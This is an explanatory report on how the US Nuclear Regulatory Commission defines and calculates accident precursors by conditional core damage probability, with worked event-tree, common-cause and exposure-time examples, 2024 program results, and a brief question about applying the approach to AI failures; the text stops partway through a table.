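# Defining accident precursors by conditional probability: the US nuclear threshold and whether AI could have one

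## What is an accident precursor, and why define it by a number?

An accident precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a possible accident sequence, the rest of which did not occur. For example, if a pump fails and a spare pump starts, the failure is a precursor to the accident that would have followed if the spare had also failed. Airlines, hospitals, chemical plants and nuclear plants all collect reports of precursors, largely because they have far more precursors than accidents to learn from.

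The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors, defines accident precursors by a probability threshold. It counts an event as a precursor only if the event's probability of leading to reactor core damage, as estimated with a risk model, is high enough, usually at least one in a million.

### Core damage and how a reactor gets there

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it still needs cooling. If cooling fails for long enough, the water level drops, the fuel heats up and its casing begins to break down. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), an NRC guide, defines core damage as damage severe enough that the radioactive material coming out of the fuel could significantly affect public health if it escaped. Core damage is less severe than core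 melt. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, the fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after it was first damaged. Core damage doesn't necessarily harm anyone outside the plant, since the building around the reactor may still hold the radioactive material in.

A calculation needs a more precise definition of core damage than that, and analysts have used different ones. A large 1990 NRC study took core damage to begin when the water fell to the top of the fuel in one common reactor type, and to two feet above the bottom of the fuel in the other. Some analysts have argued that the exact definition hardly matters in practice, because an accident sequence bad enough to damage the core would probably melt it before anyone could intervene.

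An accident that damages a reactor core starts with an initiating event, a disturbance that safety systems must respond to. For example, a pipe carrying cooling water can break, or the plant can lose offsite power, the grid supply that normally runs its pumps. The plant has several layers of safeguards, and the core is damaged only if enough of them fail. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, the first large study of reactor precursors, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) started from the premise that even high-quality safety systems with backups have a definite probability of failing when needed.

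Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for answering three questions, in the NRC's wording: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what happens if it does? The analyst lists the initiating events, estimates how often each one happens, and works out every combination of failures that could follow. In the NRC's account of the method, the analyst then adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that lead to the same outcome.

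The calculation relies mainly on two diagrams, the event tree and the fault tree. An event tree starts from one initiating event and forks at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure. In the NRC's *Event tree* glossary entry, every path ends in either safe recovery or core damage. A fault tree starts from the failure of a single safeguard and traces it back to possible causes, such as broken valves, dead batteries and human errors. It is used to calculate the probability for that safeguard's fork in the event tree.

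### Frequencies and probabilities

Reactor risk figures come in two kinds that look alike. A frequency is an average number of occurrences per unit of time, usually per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. Siu and colleagues use the example of a plant that loses offsite power with a frequency of 0.05 per year. The average gap between losses is twenty years, but individual gaps vary a great deal. If losses occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is just under 5%, and the chance of at least one in twenty years is only about 63%.

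A conditional probability is the chance that one event will happen given that another has happened. It lies between zero and one and has no unit. A core damage *frequency* of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year means that a plant in ordinary operation would suffer core damage once in ten thousand years on average. A conditional core damage *probability* of 10⁻⁴ applies to a particular incident, and means that one in ten thousand such incidents would end in core damage. The two are easy to confuse. The NRC cross-references "probability" and "frequency" in its 2013 risk glossary partly because people had used them incorrectly, and *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), a specialist's history of the NRC's work on precursors, at one point attaches "per reactor year" to a conditional probability.

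Core damage frequency is very hard to measure by counting accidents. The estimates that Siu and colleagues collected from the world's accident record run from about one in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 500. Much of that spread comes from choices about what to count, such as whether the three reactors damaged at Fukushima in 2011 are one accident or three. All the estimates also treat the plants in each group as interchangeable, which they are not. This difficulty is a large part of the appeal of precursors, which are parts of accidents and occur much more often than complete ones.

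### A tree with two safeguards

Suppose a plant loses offsite power. A diesel generator should start. If it doesn't, a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity should keep the core cool. Each fails once in ten demands, and the failures are independent. These rates are illustrative, and a real plant has more safeguards. The event tree has three paths.

| Generator | Pump | End state | Probability, given the loss of power |
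|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Safe | 0.9 |
| Fails | Works | Safe | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Fails | Fails | Core damage | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

When a plant loses power, and before anyone knows whether the generator worked, the probability of core damage is 0.01. Multiplying this by the 0.05 losses of power per year gives a core damage frequency of 0.0005 per reactor-year, or once in 2,000 reactor-years.

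Now suppose that the power goes out and the generator fails, but the pump works and the core is safe. To measure how close the plant came to an accident, the analyst treats the loss of power and the generator failure as facts and estimates how likely the pump was to fail too. That probability is 0.1, so knowing that the generator failed raises the probability of an accident from 0.01 to 0.1.

Given everything that happened that day, the probability of core damage was zero, because the pump worked. The calculation instead takes the failures as given and treats the successes as matters of chance. Minarick and Kukielka took this approach, computing the chance of severe core damage given that the precursor had occurred as it did, with the remaining safety systems failing at their expected rates. This is a convention, but a sensible one, because the pump might fail the next time a plant loses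 its generator.

The figure of 0.1 also assumes that the two failures are unrelated, which is often untrue. The NRC defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more components from a single shared cause. Suppose that half of the generator's failures come from flooding that also disables the pump. Once the generator has failed, the pump fails with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55, rather than 0.1. The probability of both failing, estimated before either has failed, rises from 0.01 to 0.055. Each number on an event tree must therefore be the probability of a failure *given what came before it*, and analysts who wrongly assume independence can make large errors. Precursor records offer some protection against this mistake. The committee report in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) points out that if two failures occur together more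 often than multiplying their separate probabilities would predict, the model has probably missed a connection between them.

A precursor can occur without an initiating event. For example, a plant's backup generator might be broken for a month while the grid supply holds, leaving the plant with one safeguard instead of two.

### The definition of 1982

Minarick and Kukielka defined precursors in words, as "important elements in a chain of events" possibly leading to core damage. A precursor might be an infrequent initiating event, or an equipment failure that could lead to severe core damage if combined with one or more other, postulated events.

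This definition describes precursors well, but it is far too broad a rule for sorting events, because almost any fault can be placed in a chain that ends in core damage if enough further failures are assumed. In the example above, the loss of power, the failed generator and the corroded connector that might have disabled it all qualify, and perhaps the skipped inspection does too. Even a routine reactor trip, in which the plant shuts itself down and everything works, is an initiating event and so the first link in many modelled sequences. The NRC leaves such trips out of its count because of their relatively low risk, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). It is therefore excluding them on a judgement about probability, even though they belong to the chain.

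Which events qualify as precursors depends entirely on what counts as "important", and in 1982 experienced engineers made that judgement. William Cottrell, who directed the centre where the study took place, conceded in his preface that the selection was subjective and that not every specialist would agree with it.

Other verbal definitions have the same problem. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, calls a precursor a situation with some, but not all, of the ingredients of a more undesirable one. He lists eighteen precursors for Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where workers found in 2002 that the head of the reactor vessel had badly degraded. They include leaking joints and deposits of boric acid, but also the alloy in the vessel's fittings, "time, temperature, and stress", truncated inspections and poor oversight. Each was arguably an ingredient, but similar plants had the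 same alloy, and every plant is subject to time, temperature and stress. Corcoran made his list in retrospect, when such lists are easy to make, and he grants that deciding which precursors deserve attention is not trivial.

A narrower definition counts only events in the accident chain as precursors. The National Academy of Engineering asked participants in its 2003 workshop to use this definition. Its *A Note on Definitions* (2004) explains that the aim was to let them discuss how an organisation looks for precursors without counting the organisation as one. The definition removes "poor oversight" from the list but leaves the corroded connector on it. The note also describes a near miss as a progression of events that stops one event short of an accident. This is closer to what a regulator wants, but counting the missing steps ignores how likely they were. A plant is one event short of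 an accident whether its last safeguard fails once in ten demands or once in ten million.

Sattison tabulates 145 events from 1984 to 1986 that analysts classed as precursors without using a numerical cut-off, although they did calculate the events' conditional core damage probabilities. The most serious event had a probability above one in a hundred, and the least serious had one between one in a billion and one in ten billion, a difference of at least a factor of ten million. Fifty-three of the events, more than a third, fell below one in a million.

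### What the number adds, and what it demands

Assigning each event a probability lets a regulator rank different kinds of failure. If a generator failure left a plant with a 10⁻³ chance of core damage and a stuck valve left it with a 10⁻⁶ chance, the regulator knows to investigate the generator failure first. Minarick and Kukielka already used probabilities to rank the 169 precursors they had selected using verbal criteria.

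A cut-off goes further than a ranking by defining which events count as precursors. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that a threshold set too high lets serious events go unreported, especially ones nobody anticipated, while one set too low buries serious events under false alarms and persuades people that the reporting system has little value. A cut-off is also more sensitive to model error than a ranking. If a model overstates every probability tenfold, the order of events stays the same, but some events move above the cut-off. In Sattison's table, 92 events lie at or above one in a million, and 29 of those are within a factor of ten of it. Correcting a tenfold overstatement could therefore remove nearly a third of the precursors, even though the events themselves had not changed.

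A fixed threshold should also make precursor counts comparable from year to year, so that a rise or fall is evidence about safety, provided the rest of the method stays the same. Sattison thought it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from the NRC's precursor reports up to 1997, because the selection criteria and the models had both changed so much.

All of this depends on having a model that covers the sequence in question, because an event tree assigns probabilities only to the paths that somebody has drawn. Relief valves had already stuck open at nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, but Corcoran remarks that few reactor engineers would have believed that operators could fail to recognise the symptoms, or that they would cut the flow of water to a core that needed more. A model that assumed operators would not make these mistakes would have scored the stuck valves as minor. Similarly,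 detailed models of reactor fires came only after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that PRA reduces the gaps in what analysts know but does not remove them. The gaps can be large even for events that have already happened. For 1990, Sattison reports 28 precursors above the threshold and another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or came with too little information.

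Reactors are about the best case for this kind of modelling because they have decades of data on pumps and valves and a stable plant layout. The National Academy of Engineering committee thought a precise definition of a reportable precursor might be impossible for new or immature technologies and for systems without a quantitative risk analysis. It also advised that even strict, high-threshold systems may need a way for people to report an unexpected event that looks severe, whether or not it fits the definition.

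It is unclear whether anyone could sort AI failures in the same way, by the probability that each would have led to a catastrophe. Doing so would require an agreed end state in place of core damage, reporting complete enough to catch the precursors, and a credible model of how a precursor could lead to that end state.

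## How does the US nuclear regulator decide that an event is a precursor?

The NRC looks for precursors through its Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program, which it set up in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Staff first screen reports of events at operating plants qualitatively, then calculate a probability for only some of the events that pass. In 2024 they started with 165 reports and identified ten precursors, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

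### From event report to precursor

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.73, requires the company that operates a plant (the licensee) to report certain kinds of events to the NRC. Most of the reports that analysts rejected in 2024 were filed about two months after the events they described. The rule doesn't cover every failure. Safety systems usually have two or more parallel "trains", each able to do the job alone, and licensees don't normally file a report when one train fails and another remains available.

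Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, reads the reports and compares each one with a set of criteria. As the NRC describes them, an event goes forward if it meets at least one of these:

- The reactor tripped unexpectedly and there was a complication, such as control rods that failed to insert or a safety system that was out for maintenance.
- The reactor tripped and the event involved a serious disturbance from a fixed list, such as a loss of offsite power or a leak of reactor coolant.
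- One or more trains of a listed safety system, such as emergency power, lost their safety function.
- The reviewer thinks, from experience, that the event could have led to core damage.
- The operator's own risk model gave a core damage probability of at least one in a million.

Everything else drops out, which in a typical year is about 85% of the reports. In 2024 it was 141 of the 165.

Only the last criterion mentions a probability, which the plant supplies. The fourth allows the kind of expert judgement used to select all the precursors in the 1982 study. The programme doesn't calculate a probability for the events it screens out, so its annual count can't be used to tell how many of them would have reached the threshold. The NRC screens events so that its analysts have more time for the riskier ones. The drawback is that an event with an unfamiliar cause that affects none of the listed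 systems is kept for analysis only if a reviewer happens to notice its importance.

An NRC analyst then reviews each remaining report. Sometimes a rough calculation with deliberately pessimistic assumptions shows that the event falls below the threshold. The analyst can also reject an event on qualitative grounds, for example because the equipment was impaired but would still have worked, or because it was out of service for less time than the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence) allow.

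Some reports are ruled out with little or no calculation, as two cases from 2024 show. At Dresden 2, in Illinois, workers found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system. A contractor for the operator concluded that the system would have worked anyway, and the operator withdrew its report. At Hatch 2, in Georgia, a similar system was unavailable for about four hours. The limit was 14 days, and the analyst didn't calculate a probability because the time was so short. Sixteen reports that year got through the first screen but didn't become precursors, and the NRC's published explanations for at least four of them contain no calculated probability.

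The analyst also searches the plant's other reports, going back up to a year, for failures that overlapped in time. Suppose a diesel generator fails its monthly test and turns out to have been broken since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, the plant had neither generator for those five days. An analyst who looked at the two outages separately would miss this.

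The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, had several overlapping failures of this kind. Analysts examined four reports about chilled water and an injection pump at Unit 1 and listed none of them as a precursor by itself. They then re-evaluated the failures together with a relief valve that had also been out of order. They filed the combined analysis under the valve problem, which became a precursor with a preliminary probability of 3×10⁻⁶.

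This search has gaps. Operators don't usually report the failure of a single train, so the analyst has to look for such failures in inspection reports or ask the NRC's regional risk analysts about them. The NRC also doesn't redo a finished analysis when a later report reveals an overlap. It considers the overlap when it analyses the later report, but only if that report passes the first screen.

Events that remain after this review get a detailed analysis. The analyst adjusts the NRC's risk model of the plant to match what happened and uses it to estimate the probability of core damage. Most of the models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so the analyst has to judge separately whether the added risk from these would put a degraded condition over the threshold.

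A second analyst and the head of the branch check every evaluation, and more senior managers check any result above the threshold. The plant's operator then has 30 days to comment on the assumptions and results before the NRC finalizes the analysis. The NRC also publishes the detailed analyses whose results fall below the threshold, so outsiders can examine some of the events that nearly qualified as precursors.

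### The two tests

The programme uses one test for degraded conditions and another for initiating events. A degraded condition is a period in which safety equipment was unavailable or impaired but nothing happened that required it. The analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) that the condition caused over the time it lasted. If ΔCDP is at least 10⁻⁶, the condition is a precursor.

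Duration therefore matters greatly. At Calvert Cliffs 1, in Maryland, a diesel generator was unavailable for nine days. This was within the plant's limit, so the event was already ruled out as a precursor, but the analyst still calculated a ΔCDP of 10⁻⁷. If the risk built up evenly, the same fault would have taken about 90 days to reach the threshold. Plants differ, but this estimate fits the other 2024 results reasonably well, since the diesel generator problems that became precursors that year all lasted at least 93 days.

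For an initiating event, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which is the probability of core damage given the event and its observed failures. The precursor threshold is either 10⁻⁶ or the plant's own CCDP for a standard event, whichever is larger. In the standard event, no safety equipment is degraded, and the plant permanently loses either its feedwater, which the main pumps supply to make steam, or its condenser, which normally removes heat by turning that steam back into water. The NRC uses whichever of these two losses gives the higher CCDP.

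In effect, the NRC compares the real event with a loss of normal cooling at a plant whose backups all work. Since 1988 this rule has excluded routine reactor trips from the count. If a reactor trips while equipment is already degraded, the analyst should run both tests, and the programme uses the higher result.

The threshold for initiating events therefore varies from plant to plant, so an event at one plant can fail to qualify even though it is riskier than one that qualifies at another, as happened in 2024.

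On 21 March a transformer failed and caught fire at Waterford, in Louisiana, and the reactor tripped. The fire badly damaged a second transformer, which cut the grid supply to one of the plant's two trains of safety equipment, and a diesel generator took over. The feedwater control valves then switched to manual, so too much water flowed in and cooled the reactor until the falling pressure triggered a safety injection signal. Pressure recovered before the pumps injected any water. The NRC put the CCDP at 6×10⁻⁶, below the 1.8×10⁻⁵ for Waterford's standard event, so the fire was not a precursor.

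On 24 July, South Texas 1 lost offsite power. The reactor tripped, and the diesel generators and backup feedwater pumps started. The event was a precursor, with a CCDP of 4×10⁻⁶, a third lower than Waterford's.

Using a plant's own standard event as a baseline makes some sense, because it separates unusual trips from those the plant would be expected to handle. But it also means, oddly, that a plant more likely than others to suffer core damage after losing its normal cooling has a higher baseline, and so can have riskier events before any of them count. At Waterford, a fire and reactor trip with a core damage probability of 6×10⁻⁶ was not a precursor, though a degraded condition that added the same probability would have been. The annual count of precursors therefore omits some events with at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, even among those the NRC analysed.

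### Higher levels and inspection colours

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* web page defines two higher levels for both kinds of event. An important precursor has a CCDP or ΔCDP of at least 10⁻⁴, and a significant precursor has one of at least 10⁻³. The NRC tracks important precursors as a separate group and tests whether they are becoming more or less frequent.

The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress, both in its annual report on abnormal occurrences and in the safety results it submits with its budget. The most recent abnormal-occurrence notice, in the Federal Register (2026), lists no events at commercial nuclear plants for the 2025 fiscal year. When an event looks like it might be a significant precursor, analysts from the NRC's three event-assessment programmes work together to assess it quickly.

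NRC inspectors use a related four-colour scale for inspection findings, which are cases where an operator did something wrong or failed to do something it should have done.

| Colour | Safety significance | Core damage probability added |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Below 10⁻⁶ |
| White | Low to moderate | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ |
| Yellow | Substantial | 10⁻⁵ to just under 10⁻⁴ |
| Red | High | 10⁻⁴ or more |

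The boundary between Green and White inspection findings is the same as the precursor threshold for degraded conditions. Since 2006 the precursor programme has therefore been able to adopt an inspection result instead of doing its own analysis, and the colour then becomes the official result. The NRC doesn't allow this if the event involved a reactor trip, if inspectors found no failing by the operator, or if they left out an overlapping failure. The programme doesn't seem to apply the reactor trip exclusion strictly, because the 2024 results list a trip at South Texas 2 as a White finding.

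Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings. Seven were White and one had a preliminary rating of "greater than Green", meaning White or above. Only the other two, both at South Texas 1, have a probability in the NRC's table of results. A colour is enough to decide whether an event is a precursor, but without probabilities the year's precursors are hard to rank, since one White finding can be almost ten times as risky as another.

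Some Green results come from a standard set of screening questions instead of a calculation. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar 2, in Tennessee, closed the wrong valve and disabled one train of a cooling system while the other was out for maintenance. The plant had neither train for four minutes. Inspectors used the screening questions to rate the mistake Green, and the precursor programme accepted the rating.

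Other Green results are close to the threshold. At Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, a faulty relay would have shut off an emergency cooling pump after a loss of offsite power. An NRC analyst assumed that the fault had lasted a year and estimated that it raised the core damage frequency by 8×10⁻⁷ per year, a fifth below the threshold. The estimate took into account the operators' ability to restart the pump. If the analyst had judged them somewhat less likely to succeed, the event could have been classified as a precursor.

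### How the programme differs from two others

The colours come from the Significance Determination Process (SDP), which the NRC uses to judge how much risk an operator's failing added. Another procedure, Management Directive 8.3, helps the NRC decide how large an inspection to launch after an event. Both procedures and the precursor programme use the same plant models and much of the same guidance, so a mistake in a plant's model could affect all three.

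The three assessments differ in timing and scope. Staff usually complete an assessment under Management Directive 8.3 within several days, often before they know exactly what failed. Analysts in the Significance Determination Process (SDP) have the inspection results, but they generally look at one failing at a time. Analysts in the precursor programme can wait for engineering studies, and they consider everything that was wrong at the plant during the event, including equipment out for ordinary maintenance and faults that nobody could be blamed for.

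The last point made a difference at Sequoyah, a plant in Tennessee where a diesel generator failed in 2023. Inspectors first treated the failure as a finding above Green that affected both reactors. After reviewing the operator's evaluation, the NRC decided that no failing by the operator had caused it, so the SDP never produced a final risk estimate. The precursor programme still analysed the failure and got a ΔCDP of 10⁻⁵ for Unit 1 and 5×10⁻⁶ for Unit 2. Both were precursors, and the result for Unit 1 was at the level of a Yellow finding.

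The results also serve different purposes. An inspection colour can affect how closely the NRC supervises a plant. The NRC sends a final precursor analysis to the operator to help it learn from the event, and uses what its analysts learned to improve the risk models.

### What the 2024 count includes

The NRC received 165 reports in 2024, and 24 of them passed the first screen. Eight of those led to nine precursors, because the NRC counts each reactor separately. A single faulty diesel generator at Susquehanna, in Pennsylvania, affected two reactors and so produced two precursors.

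The tenth precursor was a diesel generator failure at Waterford during a 24-hour test in October. The NRC put the length of the degraded condition at 94 days. Mandatory reporting is the programme's main source of events, but the operator didn't issue a licensee event report for this failure, and the NRC counted it only because of an inspection finding.

### The programme in 2026

The programme is still running. The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026, and its *Public Dashboards* page still listed the programme's database of precursors in September. The NRC itself has been reorganised, however. Power Magazine (2026) reported in February that the agency would merge its licensing and inspection teams into three "business lines", partly in response to a 2025 executive order calling for faster reactor licensing. By October the new structure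 had been in place for about 100 days (Nuclear News, *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization*, 2026).

The precursor programme belongs to the NRC's research office, which stays outside the three business lines. When the commission moved the programme there in 1998, it wanted the assessment of operating events to remain independent of licensing, and the new structure formally preserves that separation. But the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* page also says that the office will prioritise research by how much it is expected to contribute to important licensing and oversight projects. That could affect how much time analysts have for precursors.

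The cuts to inspection are more likely to affect the results. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports a cut of about 38% in safety inspection resources. The NRC will carry out a major engineering inspection every three years. The team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems will also happen every three years, instead of every two. The NRC looked at past precursors, among other safety data, when it reviewed the inspection programme.

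None of the changes Morgan Lewis lists alters the definition of a precursor or its thresholds. One reduces the consequences of White findings that operators identify themselves, but the findings will still be White. Another will lead inspectors to document fewer problems of very low significance. Individually, those problems would fall below the precursor threshold. But analysts use inspection reports to find the single-train failures that event reports leave out, so documenting fewer problems could make overlapping failures harder to spot.

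Inspection findings above Green accounted for 51% of the precursors identified in the ten years to 2024, down from 69% in the ten years to 2016. Many of those events also had a licensee event report, so the programme could have analysed them without an inspector's finding. It might have missed others, such as the generator failure at Waterford. If the number of precursors falls after the cuts, it will be hard to tell how much of the fall comes from safer plants and how much from fewer inspections.

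If the NRC required operators to report fewer kinds of events, the programme could find fewer precursors, even if the one-in-a-million threshold stayed the same. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that would revise several parts of its regulations, including Part 50, which contains the reporting requirement. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the proposal as mainly about how companies license, build and modify reactors. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

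## How is the conditional probability of core damage calculated?

To estimate how close an event came to core damage, an NRC analyst changes a risk model of the plant to match what went wrong and runs it again. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but deciding which changes to make is hard.

### The models and the software

The NRC has a standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) model for each plant. Each model contains event trees for disturbances such as a loss of offsite power, linked to fault trees for the safeguards that should respond. The model follows the plant's own design, but the failure rates are generally industry averages. A plant with unusually unreliable diesel generators will therefore look safer in the model than it is, unless an analyst replaces the average with the plant's own figure.

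Analysts run the models in a program called SAPHIRE, which searches the trees for "cut sets", combinations of failures that are enough to damage the core. One example is the loss of offsite power, both diesel generators and the last pump that could run without them. SAPHIRE calculates the probability of each cut set and combines these probabilities into a total. Each plant's operator has access to the plant's SPAR model, so it can repeat the NRC's calculation and dispute it.

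The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) gives the rules for adapting a model to an event. It is known as the RASP handbook, after the Risk Assessment Standardization Project.

### Deciding what failed

The analyst first decides which items in the model to treat as failed. An item doesn't count as failed just because it broke a rule. If a diesel generator must start and take up its load within 10 seconds but needs 20, the operator may have to report a failure. In most accident sequences, though, 20 seconds is soon enough, so the analyst should model the generator as working.

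An analyst can also count equipment as failed even though it passed a test, because SPAR models generally require equipment to run for 24 hours. For example, a pump that passes a short test but leaks oil slowly counts as failed if it would have run out of oil within that time.

If a component needed repair before it could work again, analysts set it to TRUE in SAPHIRE, meaning its failure is certain. If it was only degraded, they raise its failure probability. They can also change what the model requires, for example two pumps out of three instead of one. When there is too little information to tell how bad a fault was, analysts tend to assume a complete failure. The NRC accepts this if it makes little difference to the result, and otherwise wants the assumption stated clearly.

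If the reactor tripped, the analyst also sets the probability of the initiating event to 1, because it happened.

### Why successes don't count

Anything that worked during the event, or was not used, keeps its ordinary probability of failure. The NRC calls this the "failure memory approach". The 2025 handbook defines it in almost the same words as the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008).

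Without this convention, every event that stopped short of core damage would have a conditional probability of zero. In their report on the events of 1986, Minarick and colleagues described the conditional probability as a measure of the protection the plant had left.

The approach applies to people as well as equipment. Suppose a turbine-driven pump leaks oil after a reactor trip, and a worker reaches it in time to prevent serious damage. The analyst has to include the chance that the worker would have arrived too late and the pump would have been damaged beyond quick repair.

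However, analysts model the failures that occurred, not worse ones. If pump A failed, they can't assume that pump B failed instead, even if losing B would have been more dangerous. They may make that assumption only in a side calculation to see how much it would matter.

### A worked example

Suppose a plant loses offsite power and one of its two diesel generators fails. The other starts, and the core stays cool. The probabilities below are illustrative.

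| Step towards core damage | What happened | Probability used |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses offsite power | It did | 1 |
| The first generator fails | It did | 1 |
| The second generator fails | It worked | 0.05 |
| The alternative power supply fails | The plant didn't need it | 0.1 |
| Nobody restores offsite power in time | The core was never without cooling | 0.1 |

The CCDP is 1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5×10⁻⁴, or one in 2,000, which is high enough for the event to count as an important precursor.

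Each probability is conditional on the rows above it, so the 0.05 already accounts for the first generator's failure. A real model would have many more cut sets.

If both generators had started, the analyst would have given each a probability of failing. At 0.05 each, the CCDP would have been 2.5×10⁻⁵, one-twentieth of its value with one observed failure.

Real losses of offsite power differ even more. When South Texas 1 lost offsite power in 2024, its diesel generators started, and the event had a CCDP of 4×10⁻⁶. At Catawba 2, in South Carolina, a transformer shorted out during a storm in 1996, and a breaker fault then kept a diesel generator from supplying its part of the plant for almost two and a half hours. The NRC lists that event's CCDP as 2×10⁻³, 500 times the South Texas figure.

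### Adjusting for common causes

The second generator's failure probability has to allow for causes it may share with the first, such as a bad part or careless maintenance.

The NRC estimates this effect from industry records. For a group of three similar generators, it calculates the share of events with at least one failure that disabled exactly one generator (α₁), exactly two (α₂) or all three (α₃). In the handbook's example, each generator has a 2.7% chance of failing to keep running, and the shares are about 98.6%, 1.1% and 0.35%. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because they are averages of separate estimates.

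Before anything has failed, the probability of losing all three with a shared cause involved is about 1.05×10⁻⁴. Once one has failed, it becomes:

α₁Q₂ + α₂Q₁ + α₃ ≈ 0.00014 + 0.00029 + 0.00348 ≈ 3.9×10⁻³

Here Q₁ is the probability that a particular generator fails alone, and Q₂ is the probability that a particular pair fails together. The first term covers the case where the observed failure was isolated but the other two generators fail together. The second covers the case where the observed failure shared a cause with one other generator and the last one fails by itself. The third term, which makes up almost 90% of the total, is the probability that all three had the same problem.

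The first failure thus raises the common-cause probability 37-fold. The two remaining generators could also fail independently, with a probability of roughly 7×10⁻⁴. Counting only independent failures would underestimate the chance of losing all three by a factor of about six.

The common-cause probability depends heavily on why the first generator was unavailable. It is 3.9×10⁻³ if the generator failed, but 2.5×10⁻⁴ if it was out for planned maintenance, because nobody has observed a failure that the others might share. If the generator was so degraded that its chance of failing had risen to 10%, the probability is 1.16×10⁻⁴. Calling a generator "failed" instead of "badly degraded" therefore raises this part of the result more than thirtyfold. Some of that increase comes from a limitation of the method, which uses a single failure rate for the whole group.

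After one generator fails, operators often test the others and show that they work. The NRC doesn't lower the common-cause probability on this basis. A shared failure is unlikely even after the adjustment, so the other generators would normally pass their tests. Crediting those passes would also count observed successes, which the failure memory approach rules out. The NRC allows rare exceptions, for example if the fault was in a part that the other components don't have.

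This is consistent, but it means the CCDP can remain high even when engineers have good evidence that a fault was isolated. The NRC also keeps the adjustment because, apart from estimates of human error, common-cause failure is the main way the models reflect poor maintenance or management. These problems could affect several components without leaving an obvious link between them.

The models can also understate the risk of failures with a shared cause. They generally include such failures only among similar components in the same system, although identical valves or breakers in different systems could share a defect. In 1998 the packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps at Sequoyah, even though having two kinds of pump is meant to keep them from failing together. The NRC now recommends leaving shared causes across different systems out of the models, because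 it has so little data on them that it expects an explicit estimate to add more uncertainty than benefit.

### Crediting the operators

The analyst first runs the model assuming that the crew fixes nothing that broke during the event. The analyst then considers what the crew could have restored before the core would have been damaged. For offsite power and failed diesel generators, the analyst uses records of how quickly plants usually restore them. For most other actions, the analyst uses human reliability analysis, which estimates the chance of an error from conditions such as the time available and the quality of the procedures.

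The NRC generally gives credit only if the crew would have had enough time and people, a sign that something was wrong, and a procedure or training to follow. It also limits credit to one failed train in each system, because if two generators are broken, the crew will probably concentrate on the one that is easier to fix.

Analysts also include in the estimate any mistakes and delays by the crew during the actual repair, but even if the repair succeeded, they assign it some probability of failure.

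In the worked example, a 50% chance of repairing the first generator in time would halve the CCDP to 2.5×10⁻⁴. It is often hard to tell whether such a chance is 20%, 50% or 80%. The NRC acknowledged in 2008 that analysts and plant staff disagreed about how likely particular repairs were to succeed, and that the true probabilities might be very different from the ones it used.

### Degraded conditions

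When equipment was faulty but the reactor never tripped, no initiating event happened, so the analyst leaves them all at their usual frequencies. The analyst sets the faulty equipment to failed, calculates the new core damage frequency, and multiplies the increase by the time the fault lasted:

ΔCDP ≈ (core damage frequency with the fault − baseline frequency) × exposure time

Suppose a plant's baseline frequency is 1×10⁻⁵ per year and a failed diesel generator raises it to 4×10⁻⁵. These frequencies are illustrative, but the generator failure at Waterford in 2024 had an exposure time of 94 days. Over that period:

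ΔCDP ≈ 3×10⁻⁵ per year × (94/365) years ≈ 7.7×10⁻⁶

The subtraction removes the risk that the plant would have faced without the fault. With these figures, the fault would have reached the precursor threshold of 10⁻⁶ after about 12 days.

The exposure time is often uncertain, because standby equipment can break without anyone noticing until the next test. If the fault probably dates from the last successful run, the analyst counts the whole period since that run, plus the repair time. If the component could have failed at any point since that run, for example through corrosion, the analyst counts half the period plus the repair time. Suppose the 94 days consist of 90 days between tests and four days of repairs. Under the second rule, the exposure time is 49 days and the ΔCDP falls to 4.0×10⁻⁶.

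Some components wear out only while they are running. In the handbook's example, a component runs for four hours in each monthly test and breaks down in the ninth month, after a total of 36 hours. The analyst works back to the point when it had less than 24 hours of running left, and counts it as failed from then on. That gives an exposure time of six months, even though the component passed several tests during that period.

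The NRC usually caps the exposure time at one year. A design flaw that has been in a plant for twenty years therefore gets the same ΔCDP as one present for a year, if both raise the core damage frequency by the same amount. The analyst should mention the longer duration, but it doesn't affect the result. The cap makes sense for comparing yearly results, but it understates the total risk from old faults.

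### Overlapping outages

The NRC calls overlapping outages "windowed events". To analyse one, it divides the exposure time into periods according to what was out of service, calculates a ΔCDP for each period, and adds them up.

In the previous example, suppose that the plant's other generator was also out for five of the 94 days, and that losing both generators adds 1×10⁻³ per year (also an illustrative figure) to the core damage frequency.

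| Period | Days | Added core damage frequency | ΔCDP |
|---|---|---|---|
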